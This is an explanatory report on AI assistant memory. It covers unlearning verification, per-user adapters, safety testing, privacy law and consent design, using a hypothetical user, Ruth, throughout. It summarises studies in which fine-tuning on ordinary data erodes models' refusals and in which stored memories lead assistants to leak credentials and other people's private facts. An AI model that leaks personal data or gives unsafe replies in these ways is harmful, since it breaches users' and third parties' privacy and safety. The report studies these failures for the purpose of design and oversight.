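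A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish it from one that had never seen the facts (p > 0.1). A bigger or better test might still detect a difference. The unlearning method was Lizzo and Heck's own, and it was the only one of the seven they compared that passed even in English. They conclude that this kind of testing can't certify deletion.

Tests can also wrongly suggest that a model has retained knowledge. Evaluators often train a model briefly on related data after unlearning and check whether the forgotten knowledge comes back. Feng and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, which predates the fictitious authors in the test and so had no knowledge of them to recover. Training it on questions about some of the authors still improved its answers about others.

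Feng and colleagues also question evidence from attacks that search for a prompt to bring knowledge back. One such attack used 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Answering 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have contained the answers. Hu and colleagues' postcode result is less open to this objection, because they supplied only the format of a postcode and the same treatment extracted nothing from the model without the data.

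Whether unlearning appears to have worked also depends on the test. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods for removing hazardous knowledge and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it doesn't measure the model's free-form answers. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) calls evaluation arguably as hard as unlearning itself. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. A successful test gives a company reason to expect that a fact won't turn up in ordinary use, but not enough evidence to tell Ruth that the fact is gone.

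### The Separable Expert Architecture

A company that keeps each user's contribution separate from the start doesn't need to make a model unlearn it later. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system built on this principle at Microsoft AI. The system combines a general language model, whose weights are frozen, with four shared adapters, called experts, for security, programming, data queries and general instructions. The researchers trained the experts on subject matter, not user data.

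Each user has a separate folder of 2 to 5 MB. It contains a list of numbers that adjusts how much each expert contributes, a set of vectors that shift the model's internal activity towards a preferred style, and a personal adapter of rank 4. When a question arrives, a router gives each expert i a starting weight w₀ᵢ, and the user's list b adjusts it:

w̃ᵢ = w₀ᵢ + λbᵢ

The system replaces negative results with zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. Suppose the router's weights are 0.4 for security, 0.3 for programming, 0.2 for data and 0.1 for general instructions. If the user's list has 0.4 for programming and zero elsewhere, and λ is 0.5, the programming weight rises to 0.5 and the total to 1.2. After rescaling, the programming expert's share is about 42%, up from 30%. The system then combines the experts with the personal adapter, adds the style vectors at three layers and generates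 the answer.

Training the personal adapter leaves the base model and the experts unchanged, so deleting the folder ends the user's influence on the running system. Before deleting it, the system answers general questions without loading the folder and compares the token frequencies with those in saved answers from the non-personalized model. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. An answer passes if its divergence is no more than twice the normal variation between repeated answers, or about 0.30 nats here.

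| Divergence allowed, as a multiple of normal variation | Phi-3.5-mini pass rate | Llama-3.1-8B pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| 2 (the researchers' choice) | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The reported pass rate of 82–89% probably doesn't mean that the remaining deletions failed, because both sides of each comparison came from the same shared weights with no user folder loaded. Schneider and colleagues attribute the failed checks to randomness in how a model picks its words, which is the most likely explanation. The table shows that the pass rate depends heavily on how much randomness the check allows.

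They also report that passes lie below 0.30 nats and failures above it, with no ambiguous group in between. They take this as a sign that removal is all or nothing, but 0.30 is roughly the pass mark, so any set of scores would divide there.

A more serious gap is that they don't report the divergence for answers produced with the folder loaded. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how often the check would catch a folder that was still in use. The design gives better assurance, because an engineer can inspect the training code and confirm that no user data reaches the shared files.

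Schneider and colleagues tested isolation by measuring how much more alike different users' answers were than the shared model would explain. This "contamination" was 0.009 for Phi and 0.049 for Llama. The four users were synthetic: a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user. Each matched one of the four experts, and the researchers acknowledge that this arrangement is the easiest to keep separate. Two security specialists with different habits would have made a harder test.

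The study has 966 deletion comparisons, but they all involve the same four users. If a fault affected one user in a hundred, a random sample of four would miss it 96% of the time. The researchers leave testing with real users and deliberate attacks to future work.

They also point out that the folder is a convenient target, because a thief could load it into a local copy of an open base model. They propose later updating the experts from users' interactions, adding noise to limit each person's influence. That would be shared training again, so deleting a user's folder would no longer remove everything the system had learned from that user.

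### One model to test, or a million

A shared model is easier to oversee than a separate adapter for each user. Before releasing a shared model, a provider can test it with thousands of dangerous questions, and correcting a fault once fixes it for every user. Each personal adapter creates a different model that needs its own test. With a million adapters, a safety test of 1,000 questions requires a billion answers instead of 1,000. If the provider retrained the adapters every night, it would have to repeat the test each time.

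This matters more because even harmless, ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues' 2023 work and several later studies for this finding.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on two open models. They trained each one on ordinary instructions and answers, then sent it harmful requests and counted the unsafe replies.

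| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe replies | Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Personal adapters normally use LoRA, so the dramatic results from training all the weights don't apply to them. LoRA training with 100 examples did no harm to either standard model. With 5,000, Llama gave unsafe replies about seven times as often as before, while Qwen got only slightly worse. But Guo and colleagues also gave another copy of Llama extra safety training, which cut its rate of unsafe replies to zero. LoRA training with 100 examples then raised that rate to 24.5%.

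Someone with a few dozen emails is at the low end of this range. Dennis and colleagues' nightly method, with about 18,000 examples per user, is well above it. The comparison is loose because Guo and colleagues used general instructions rather than personal histories, and commercial assistants run on much larger models.

The damage appears shallow. After Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, the internal signal for refusing was still present, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it near the output. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. Ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000.

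A provider could therefore add safety examples to every user's training, but would still have to check that they worked for each user. Screening the ordinary data would not be enough. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, but Llama still gave unsafe replies more than half the time after full training on them.

### Testing with an empty memory

Users of a shared model have the same weights but different memory stores, so a provider that tests the model only with an empty store doesn't learn how it behaves with users' stored memories. This weakens the oversight argument for a shared model.

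Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how accumulated memory affects the safety of an assistant's replies. They ran office assistants through about 4,000 interactions at a simulated medical practice and about 4,000 at a simulated university registrar, and also used real emails from the energy company Enron. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests with and without it. They counted an unsafe reply only if they could trace it to stored text and it did not occur without the memory.

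The failures generally became more common as the memory filled, even though nobody had planted anything malicious. In the simulated workplaces, systems that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent items mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading these as everyday rates, because their stress test uses requests on which at least one system had already failed. In one of their examples, an assistant puts details of one patient's treatment into a reply to another patient. Ruth's assistant has no other patients to confuse her with, but it could still act on an outdated fact.

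Tests closer to a consumer assistant also found problems. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored memories about a user. The median failure rate was 53% when the answer should not have used a memory and 97% when memories could reinforce the user's biases. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that harmless memories affect how models judge the intent behind harmful requests. For instance, a record that someone works in a pharmacy might make a question about fatal doses look like a professional one.

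So testing a shared model once isn't enough. But only text varies between users, and text is much easier to work with than weights. A provider can write several thousand sample memory stores, test the model with each, and correct any faults it finds in the shared model for all users.

The provider can also examine the retrieved records before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor for this caught 97% to 98% of the failures in simulated workplaces, although its other scores imply that about half its warnings were false alarms. An adapter has no readable records to examine. A user with an adapter will usually have a memory store as well, so the provider would have to test the two together.

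### When the provider changes the model

When a company replaces the model behind its assistant, it does not have to convert a stored memory such as "User is allergic to penicillin", because the new model can read the same text. If the company also changes its embedding model, it has to recompute the embeddings, but the records stay the same.

An adapter is a correction BA to a particular matrix W. If a new base model's matrix has different dimensions, the sum W + BA is undefined. If the dimensions match, the old correction is still unlikely to have the same effect, because the numbers in a separately trained W generally play different roles. Schneider and colleagues state that their system needs new personal adapters whenever the base model changes. At Dennis and colleagues' estimate of $5 per user for a night's training, retraining adapters once for a million users would cost $5 million.

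Retraining also requires the original data, so a provider that wants to carry personal adapters from one model to the next has to keep users' conversations or the training examples made from them. Deleting an adapter leaves that material behind, so the provider has to find and delete it too.

External records carry over when the model changes, but the behaviour they produce may differ. In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave programming agents built on four different models the same routine notes and checked whether they leaked credentials. Leaks increased with the amount of memory in every combination of model and platform tested, most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. The surrounding software matters as well. GPT-5.4 leaked in up to 10% of tasks on one platform and 30% on another, although with only 20 tasks that is a difference between two leaks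 and six.

*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) suggests one reason why the same text can have different effects. Tanner gave an agent a document describing its character and values and compared its answers with those of the model alone. On some questions the document added behaviour the model otherwise lacked, and on others it moved the model away from answers its training favoured. The evidence is weak because it comes from one agent, which Tanner himself works with. But if he is right, the effect of a standing instruction depends partly on what the model would have done without it, which may differ in a new model.

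After an upgrade, Ruth's assistant might start mentioning her allergy when she asks for a recipe, or stop connecting it with amoxicillin, even though the record hasn't changed. Before switching, a provider can check for such changes by running the old and new models on the same sample stores and questions and comparing their answers.

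## Asking for consent to store and use personal facts

When an assistant is in use, its memory store fills with facts about real people, including some who have never used the app. A user who lets a company keep a chat hasn't necessarily agreed to let it extract facts from that chat or bring them up in a later, unrelated conversation. European law doesn't always require the user's consent for these steps, but the company must have a legal ground for each purpose.

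### One question, seven decisions

Suppose Ruth types: "I take lithium. Can I carry on with it if I'm trying for a baby? My sister had a miscarriage last year and I'm worried." Her message raises seven separate decisions.

- **Keeping the chat.** Ruth may want to reread the answer before she sees her doctor.
- **Extracting a fact.** The memory writer could save "User takes lithium" as a record that outlasts the chat.
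- **Inferring a fact.** Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so the memory writer could record that Ruth has it. She never said so, and doctors sometimes prescribe lithium for depression too.
- **Using the fact in another conversation.** If Ruth later asks about ibuprofen, the assistant should know about the lithium, because the two can interact. If she asks for help with a job application, she probably doesn't want it to come up.
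- **Reading connected apps.** The assistant could search her email for letters from the clinic.
- **Advertising.** The company could show her ads for fertility treatment.
- **Training.** The company could use the message to train the model that everyone shares.

Ruth might agree to the first two and refuse the rest. A saved chat keeps her own words where she expects to find them, but an inferred diagnosis is a new claim about her that she may never see.

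### What the assistants do by default

The main assistants make several of these decisions by default and combine others in a single switch. The table covers personal accounts and draws on OpenAI and Anthropic help pages, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and launch announcements, and a guide to Copilot from Which?, the UK consumer organisation. The Meta AI row relies on Meta's announcements.

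| Assistant and date | Memory by default | What the user can check | Training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Varies by plan and region | A summary that may omit details, and sources under some replies | On, with its own switch |
| Gemini, October 2026 | On at its 2026 launch in Europe | An editable summary, for eligible users | On whenever chat history is on |
| Claude, August 2026 | On, except for sensitive topics | Every saved topic, with a notice for each sensitive one | Has its own switch |
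| Copilot, mid-2026 | Learns from past conversations | Chat history, and a button that deletes all memory | Separate switches for text and voice |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Saves details from one-to-one chats | Saved memories, which the user can delete | On, with an objection form in the EU |

Default memory settings can change after launch. Anthropic introduced Claude's memory in September 2025 with the feature off by default (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but it is now on by default for personal plans.

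None of these companies asks the user to approve every ordinary memory. ChatGPT users can inspect the automatically written summary afterwards, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable. Some users have objected to losing the older itemised list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they used the list to configure the assistant. A few complaints don't show what most users want, but an itemised list makes it easier to find and reject a particular statement.

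Gemini's "Keep activity" setting controls both whether Google saves chats to a user's account and whether it may train on them. If Ruth turns it off, Google won't train on her future chats unless she sends feedback, but those chats won't appear in her history and Gemini will lose access to Gmail. She therefore can't keep Gemini's answer about lithium in her account and refuse to let Google train on it. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot let users make the two choices separately.

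ChatGPT and Claude also differ in how they treat chats held while memory is off. If Ruth turns memory back on, ChatGPT may draw new information from any chat still in her history, including the one about lithium. Claude leaves out conversations held while its memory was paused. Turning on Claude's setting for sensitive topics doesn't affect earlier chats either, so the user's agreement applies only to later ones.

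### Temporary chats, age and place

A temporary chat lets Ruth ask her question without creating a memory. In ChatGPT, she chooses before the first message whether the chat may read her existing memories. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can use. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default and doesn't train on them either, according to its *Use incognito chats*.

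Claude users can also turn memory off for a single conversation. Claude won't read or add to its memory in that chat, but the transcript stays in the user's history and Claude can find it in a later search. If Ruth did this, Claude wouldn't save the record "User takes lithium", but it might still use that fact in a future answer.

Google began offering past-chat memory in the UK on 29 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*, and in the rest of Europe around the same time. Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to other apps, has had a narrower release. In August 2026 Google excluded the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria, and required users elsewhere to be over 18. OpenAI lets parents manage memory on a teenager's linked account. For most online services that rely on a child's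 consent, EU law requires the child to be at least 16, though a country may lower this age to 13. A parent must authorise consent for younger children.

Companies also differ on whether they use chats for advertising. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to personalize ads in most countries, though not in the EU or UK at first. It said it would exclude health, religion and several other sensitive subjects. OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's cheaper US plans in February 2026 and said it would use past chats, among other things, to choose them.

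### Consent is only one legal basis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data by companies that serve people in the EU, and the UK has a very similar law. For each purpose, a company needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the company or someone else.

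A contract covers only what is necessary to provide the service. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" as objectively indispensable, and doubted that a social network needed to personalize content. An assistant has to process Ruth's question to answer it. The company would have a harder time arguing that it must also remember next month that she takes lithium, because assistants worked for years without memory.

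To rely on legitimate interests, the company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. The person can also object to the processing. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models and included people's reasonable expectations when weighing the company's interest against their rights. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interests in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That was a preliminary ruling about public material, so it gives little support for training on a private question about medicines.

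Consent has to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must give it through a statement or a clear action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In Planet49 (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent.

Google uses several of these bases for Gemini in the EU and UK:

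- It relies on a contract to answer queries.
- It relies on legitimate interests to improve its models.
- It relies on consent for features including Memory.

Google also lists legitimate interests as its legal basis for using past conversations to give more relevant answers. This use sounds much like what Memory does, so users may not be able to tell which processing stops when they withdraw consent.

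Google says in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that memory is on by default. Failing to turn it off doesn't by itself meet the GDPR's definition of consent. Google may obtain agreement on a screen that the announcement doesn't mention, so the default alone doesn't prove a breach. But a builder who relies on consent shouldn't copy the default without such a screen.

In April 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data and had no effective age checks.

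### Health facts need more than an ordinary legal basis

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. Having a contract or a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. To store "User takes lithium" for future convenience, a company will usually need the user's explicit consent, meaning that the user expressly agrees to this use of their health data. Mentioning lithium to get an answer is weak evidence that the user agreed to a permanent record.

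The rule also covers inferences. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal sexual orientation and so fell under Article 9. By the same reasoning, a record that a user has bipolar disorder is health data even if the assistant guessed it, and it may be protected even if the guess is wrong.

Claude's opt-in setting for sensitive topics fits this rule best. According to Anthropic, the first time Claude declines to save a sensitive fact, it shows a notice that lets the user turn the setting on, so the user has a concrete example when deciding. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive fact. Claude never saves certain information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

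Gemini may use sensitive information from chats for personalization whenever Memory is on, and Google suggests using a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want Gemini to remember. OpenAI says sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and advises people to review their settings. Both approaches depend on users thinking about memory before they share something sensitive, such as a question about their medicine.

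### Seeing, correcting and moving the data

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, point out that saved memories are typically stored where a company can search them. This makes legal rights much easier to apply to them than to facts encoded in a model's weights. Under the GDPR, a company normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more months in complex cases.

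The right of access entitles Ruth to a copy of her personal data, including inferences about her, and to any available information about the source of data she didn't provide herself. ChatGPT's memory summary wouldn't fully answer such a request because it leaves things out. The right to rectification lets her have a false diagnosis corrected. She can also ask for erasure, for instance if the company relied on her consent and she withdraws it. A company that can't trace its copies of a fact will have difficulty erasing them.

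The right to data portability is narrower than the right of access. Ruth can ask for a structured, machine-readable copy of the data she provided, but only if the company processes it automatically and relies on consent or a contract. Even then, guidance from European regulators excludes inferences, so the right covers her statement about lithium but not the guess about bipolar disorder, which she still has the right to see. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, she has no right to portability, but she does have the right to object to the processing.

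Companies have a duty to keep stored personal facts accurate even when nobody complains. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the assistant concludes that the user no longer has the allergy, the record is potentially dangerous, and the company has an accuracy problem under Article 5 of the GDPR.

### The United States mostly relies on opting out

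The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumer data. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover what Ruth types into an assistant on her own account.

HIPAA does affect the use of assistant memory at work. OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to enter patient information when using its improved memory, because the company's HIPAA agreement doesn't cover the feature. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organizations with HIPAA agreements. A receptionist at Ruth's clinic could therefore face tighter limits on recording that Ruth takes lithium than Ruth's own assistant does.

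The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company breaking its promises about how it uses chats. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders began a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. A separate federal law generally requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13.

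State laws add rights. California's privacy law lets people see, delete and correct their data, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information. Loomba and Leong note that the law also treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further for health data by requiring consent to collect more than a company needs to provide the service the person asked for. It also covers health information inferred from other data. A company that wants one design for every market would do best to ask before it saves health facts.

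### People who never agreed

Ruth's message also reveals her sister's miscarriage. Ruth can consent to the use of her own data, but she can't consent for another adult, and her sister may not know the assistant exists.

The GDPR exempts Ruth when she discusses her family for purely personal reasons, but it doesn't exempt the company whose service she uses. If the company saves a record of her sister's miscarriage, it is handling health data about an identifiable person. This is true even if the record doesn't name the sister, because "Ruth's sister" is enough to identify her.

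When a user asks Gemini to summarize an email from a named contact, Google processes the contact's data under legitimate interests, not the account holder's consent. This is a plausible basis for a single request about an ordinary email, but it isn't enough for the miscarriage, because a legitimate interest isn't an exception to Article 9. None of the exceptions seems to fit an assistant that stores a relative's medical history in case it proves useful.

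The company may also have a duty to tell the sister. When a company obtains personal data from someone other than the person it describes, Article 14 normally requires the company to inform that person within a month. A company with millions of users might invoke the exception for cases where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it would still need a legal basis for keeping the record.

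The sister's rights are hard to use. To find what the assistant has stored about her, the company would have to search Ruth's records and decide whether "my sister" refers to her. Giving her everything it found might reveal what Ruth told the assistant in private, so the company would have to protect Ruth's rights as well.

Assistants have reasons to remember people other than the user. Ruth would find it tedious to explain who her sister is every time, and Anthropic says Claude remembers the people in a user's work and life. But a name and relationship reveal far less than a medical history. Anthropic describes its sensitive category in terms of the user's own health, so it is unclear whether Claude would treat Ruth's sister's miscarriage as sensitive.

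A builder can reduce the problem by having the assistant save only what the user needs. If Tom says that his manager is off work with depression, the assistant can save "Tom's manager is away until June" and leave out the reason. It can still use the full story to answer Tom's question without storing it. Records about other people could also expire sooner.

### Connecting an inbox

When Ruth connects her inbox, she lets an AI company's assistant read emails that other people meant for her. Google tells users that Personal Intelligence can provide insights about "your relationships, and people in your world". To connect Google Photos, a user must turn on a feature that groups pictures by the faces in them, including other people's faces.

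In March 2026, Google asked for consent through a card in Gemini that let users connect all, some or none of the available apps. After a user opted in, personalization was on in each new chat unless she turned it off there. Users had a clear choice about which apps Gemini could read, but they had to decide before they knew which emails it would use, or for what. A user who agreed so that Gemini could find a hotel booking also let it find a letter from her psychiatrist.

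Turning personalization off for one chat stops Gemini from using connected apps and past chats in that conversation, but Google can still save the conversation and use it to personalize another one. To remove a fact that came from an app, Ruth has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the fact. If she only deletes the original email, Gemini's answers may take days to change.

An assistant can also send personal facts to other services. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better web search, such as a user's dietary preferences when she looks for a restaurant. In Ruth's case, a search for antenatal classes could include "lithium". A builder should treat sending a remembered fact to another service as a separate use, and ask the user first if the fact is sensitive.

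### Moving memories to another assistant

On 26 March 2026 Google launched a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two methods. To import memories, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which replies with the information it has about her, and she pastes the reply into Gemini. To import chats, she downloads her history and uploads it as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB. The upload carries over the text of chats but not images or files generated in the old app.

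The tool is available only to users aged 18 or over with personal accounts. At launch it was unavailable in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, according to a footnote in Google's *Make the switch*. Google began extending it to Europe a month later, together with past-chat memory, as The Decoder reported in *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*.

Importing memories and chats from another assistant can undo a choice the user made there. Google saves the imported data in the user's activity and may train its models on it. If Ruth had turned off training in ChatGPT and then moved her history to Gemini without changing Google's setting, Google could train on her question about lithium. Google advertises that the import can include a sibling's name, so information about Ruth's sister may go to a second company without the sister's knowledge.

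The memory half of the tool transfers a model's description of the user, which may contain errors and inferences. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) examines the sample "User Onboarding Memory Log" in Google's launch demo and observes that such a log records "what a system decided you meant" more than what someone said. Google could receive a guess about bipolar disorder that looks exactly like something Ruth had stated.

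Claude's version is meant to preserve more of the original. Using the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, users ask their old assistant for their own words where possible and the date it saved each memory. Anthropic invites users to exclude sensitive information and to review the entries after the import. It also warns that the feature is experimental and that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

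### A memory that the user controls

Copying memories between companies creates a new set of records. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop organized with the Gates Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Mozilla, proposes a single store that the user controls and that assistants would have to request facts from.

When an assistant requested personal facts, a policy service would check which categories the user had allowed it to read, and for how long. A "context router" would then select the few permitted records that the task needed and remove unrelated details. A log would record who read or changed each fact. The store would keep the user's statements separate from a model's inferences and let the user correct both.

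This would let Ruth make several of the seven decisions separately. She could let a pharmacy's assistant see which medicines she takes for one day and prevent a job-application tool from reading any health records. In a similar example from the workshop report, a parent lets a child's new clinic see only vaccination records.

The proposal depends on companies adopting it. Earlier personal data stores, such as Solid pods, gave people similar control but attracted few users. Stanford HAI says few people used them because running one's own storage was troublesome, few services were compatible, and permissions were hard to express in ordinary language. It thinks language models help with the last problem, because people can now say what they want to share. But the companies with the richest records gain the most from keeping them, and they have not agreed on a common format.

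Most current memory systems send text to an outside model that summarizes and selects it, so even a private store may expose its contents. The workshop didn't settle whether users should grant permission by subject, purpose or session, or how a withdrawal should reach every service that has already received data. If Ruth stopped the pharmacy's assistant from reading her store, she still couldn't take back a copy it had already saved. Stanford HAI describes an architecture but doesn't report a trial with users.

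### How often to ask

Asking Ruth before saving anything would be the simplest way to respect her choices, but it would interrupt her often. If she sends 30 messages a day and the assistant proposes a memory for one in ten, it would ask her three times a day, or 1,095 times a year, mostly about things like her preference for short replies.

People soon stop reading consent requests. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested differently worded consent dialogs on more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, apparently because they had learned to click through those. They had chosen to install a privacy tool, so users of a general assistant may be even less careful. When a user approves a prompt out of habit, the company has a record of the click but little evidence of what the user wants.

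If consent is left to the settings page, people may not know what to look for. *"It's a Fair Game"* (2024), a study based on interviews with 19 chatbot users, found that mistaken ideas about how the systems worked limited people's understanding of the privacy risks. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Neither study measured how many people change their memory settings, and ChatGPT has since moved many users to a different memory system. But the findings make it hard to assume that someone who leaves memory on has reviewed and accepted what it contains.

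A better arrangement is to ask once about ordinary memories and individually about those most likely to matter, including health and other sensitive facts, inferences about them, and private information about other people. If these make up one in twenty of the proposed memories, Ruth would see about 55 requests a year. Each request should show the exact sentence to be saved and offer to use it for the current answer only. A request to save "User has bipolar disorder" would let Ruth catch the wrong guess before it was saved.

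The assistant also needs a rule for when it can't ask. Older versions of Claude's mobile app can't display the notice about sensitive memories, so Anthropic has Claude leave those facts unsaved there. Background programs that write memories after a chat ends need a similar rule, since the user isn't there to answer. They could hold a proposed sensitive memory until the user's next visit and discard it if she doesn't respond.

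## Limiting what the assistant recalls, and where

Even a memory the user agreed to can cause problems later. The assistant may bring the fact up in the wrong conversation, keep using it after it has stopped being true, or apply it to the wrong person. These errors can happen without an attacker, though outsiders can also plant false memories.

In a case reported in 2026, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated, so that it would leave her out of a trip he was planning. The chatbot then kept bringing up the divorce, according to *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it linked his stress to the divorce.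 He objected, but says the chatbot "wouldn't let go of it".

Del Rosario had supplied the fact himself, and it was true. It was useful for planning a trip but unwelcome almost everywhere else. The article doesn't name the chatbot, so the cause is uncertain, but an assistant that adds a user's whole profile to every prompt could easily behave this way. Del Rosario still likes the feature when it remembers that his children need car seats.

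A stale fact can do more damage, because the user may not notice it. In one of the article's examples, someone tells a chatbot that they are training for a marathon and later tears a knee ligament without mentioning it. The chatbot keeps planning meals and exercise for an athlete. In another, a parent asks about ADHD symptoms for a child, and weeks later the chatbot tailors its productivity advice to attention problems the parent doesn't have. Google has described a similar error, in which Gemini sees hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course and concludes that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son.

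Shared accounts combine these problems. If Ruth and her partner use the same account, the software treats them as one user. He might ask about antibiotics and get a warning about an allergy he doesn't have, or ask about painkillers and learn from the answer that Ruth takes lithium.

### Whether a fact belongs in the new setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and the terms on which people shared it. Ruth's doctor can tell a pharmacist that she takes lithium, because patients expect that. If her assistant puts the same fact in a letter to her landlord, it breaks the norm. Marking the fact "private" wouldn't distinguish the two cases,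 because the pharmacist needs to know it.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a test. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each and about 46 writing tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, GPT-5 judged whether the message needed each fact or should leave it out. It did this from three points of view, ranging from someone very protective of their privacy to someone unconcerned about it, and the test uses only the labels on which all three agreed. On average, a task had about 7 facts labeled as needed and about 84 labeled as ones to leave out.

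The tested models received all the memories and wrote five drafts for each task. The researchers then calculated two scores. Completeness is the average share of needed facts that a message included. The violation score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have left them out.

| Model | Violation score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
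| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation score of 25.1% doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. It counts a fact as leaked even if only one of many drafts revealed it. If a model reveals a fact with probability p in each draft, the chance that at least one of n independent drafts reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

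If each draft has an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 40 drafts is 55%. With one draft per task, GPT-5's leakage score rose from 0.1% after the first task to 9.6% after 40. A low leak rate per message can therefore expose much of a long-term user's history.

Some of the leaks were plainly inappropriate. One message to a human resources office included the case number of the user's divorce, and one to emergency room staff included a withheld bonus. The test's prompt may have encouraged this by telling models that memories "should be considered" in composing the response. But the judge counted only facts that the message stated in full, not hints or partial disclosures. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

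GPT-5 was better at choosing the right subject than the right details. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts needed but also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. A system that separates health from finance can't prevent that error, because both sets of facts are financial.

Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed. Reasoning before answering worked better in the one comparison that isolated its effect. A Qwen model that reasoned first committed fewer violations, and its answers were almost as complete.

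Further training can reduce or increase inappropriate sharing. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a 4-billion-parameter model's violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make it share too much, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% in a test of workplace agents that retrieve a company's internal information.

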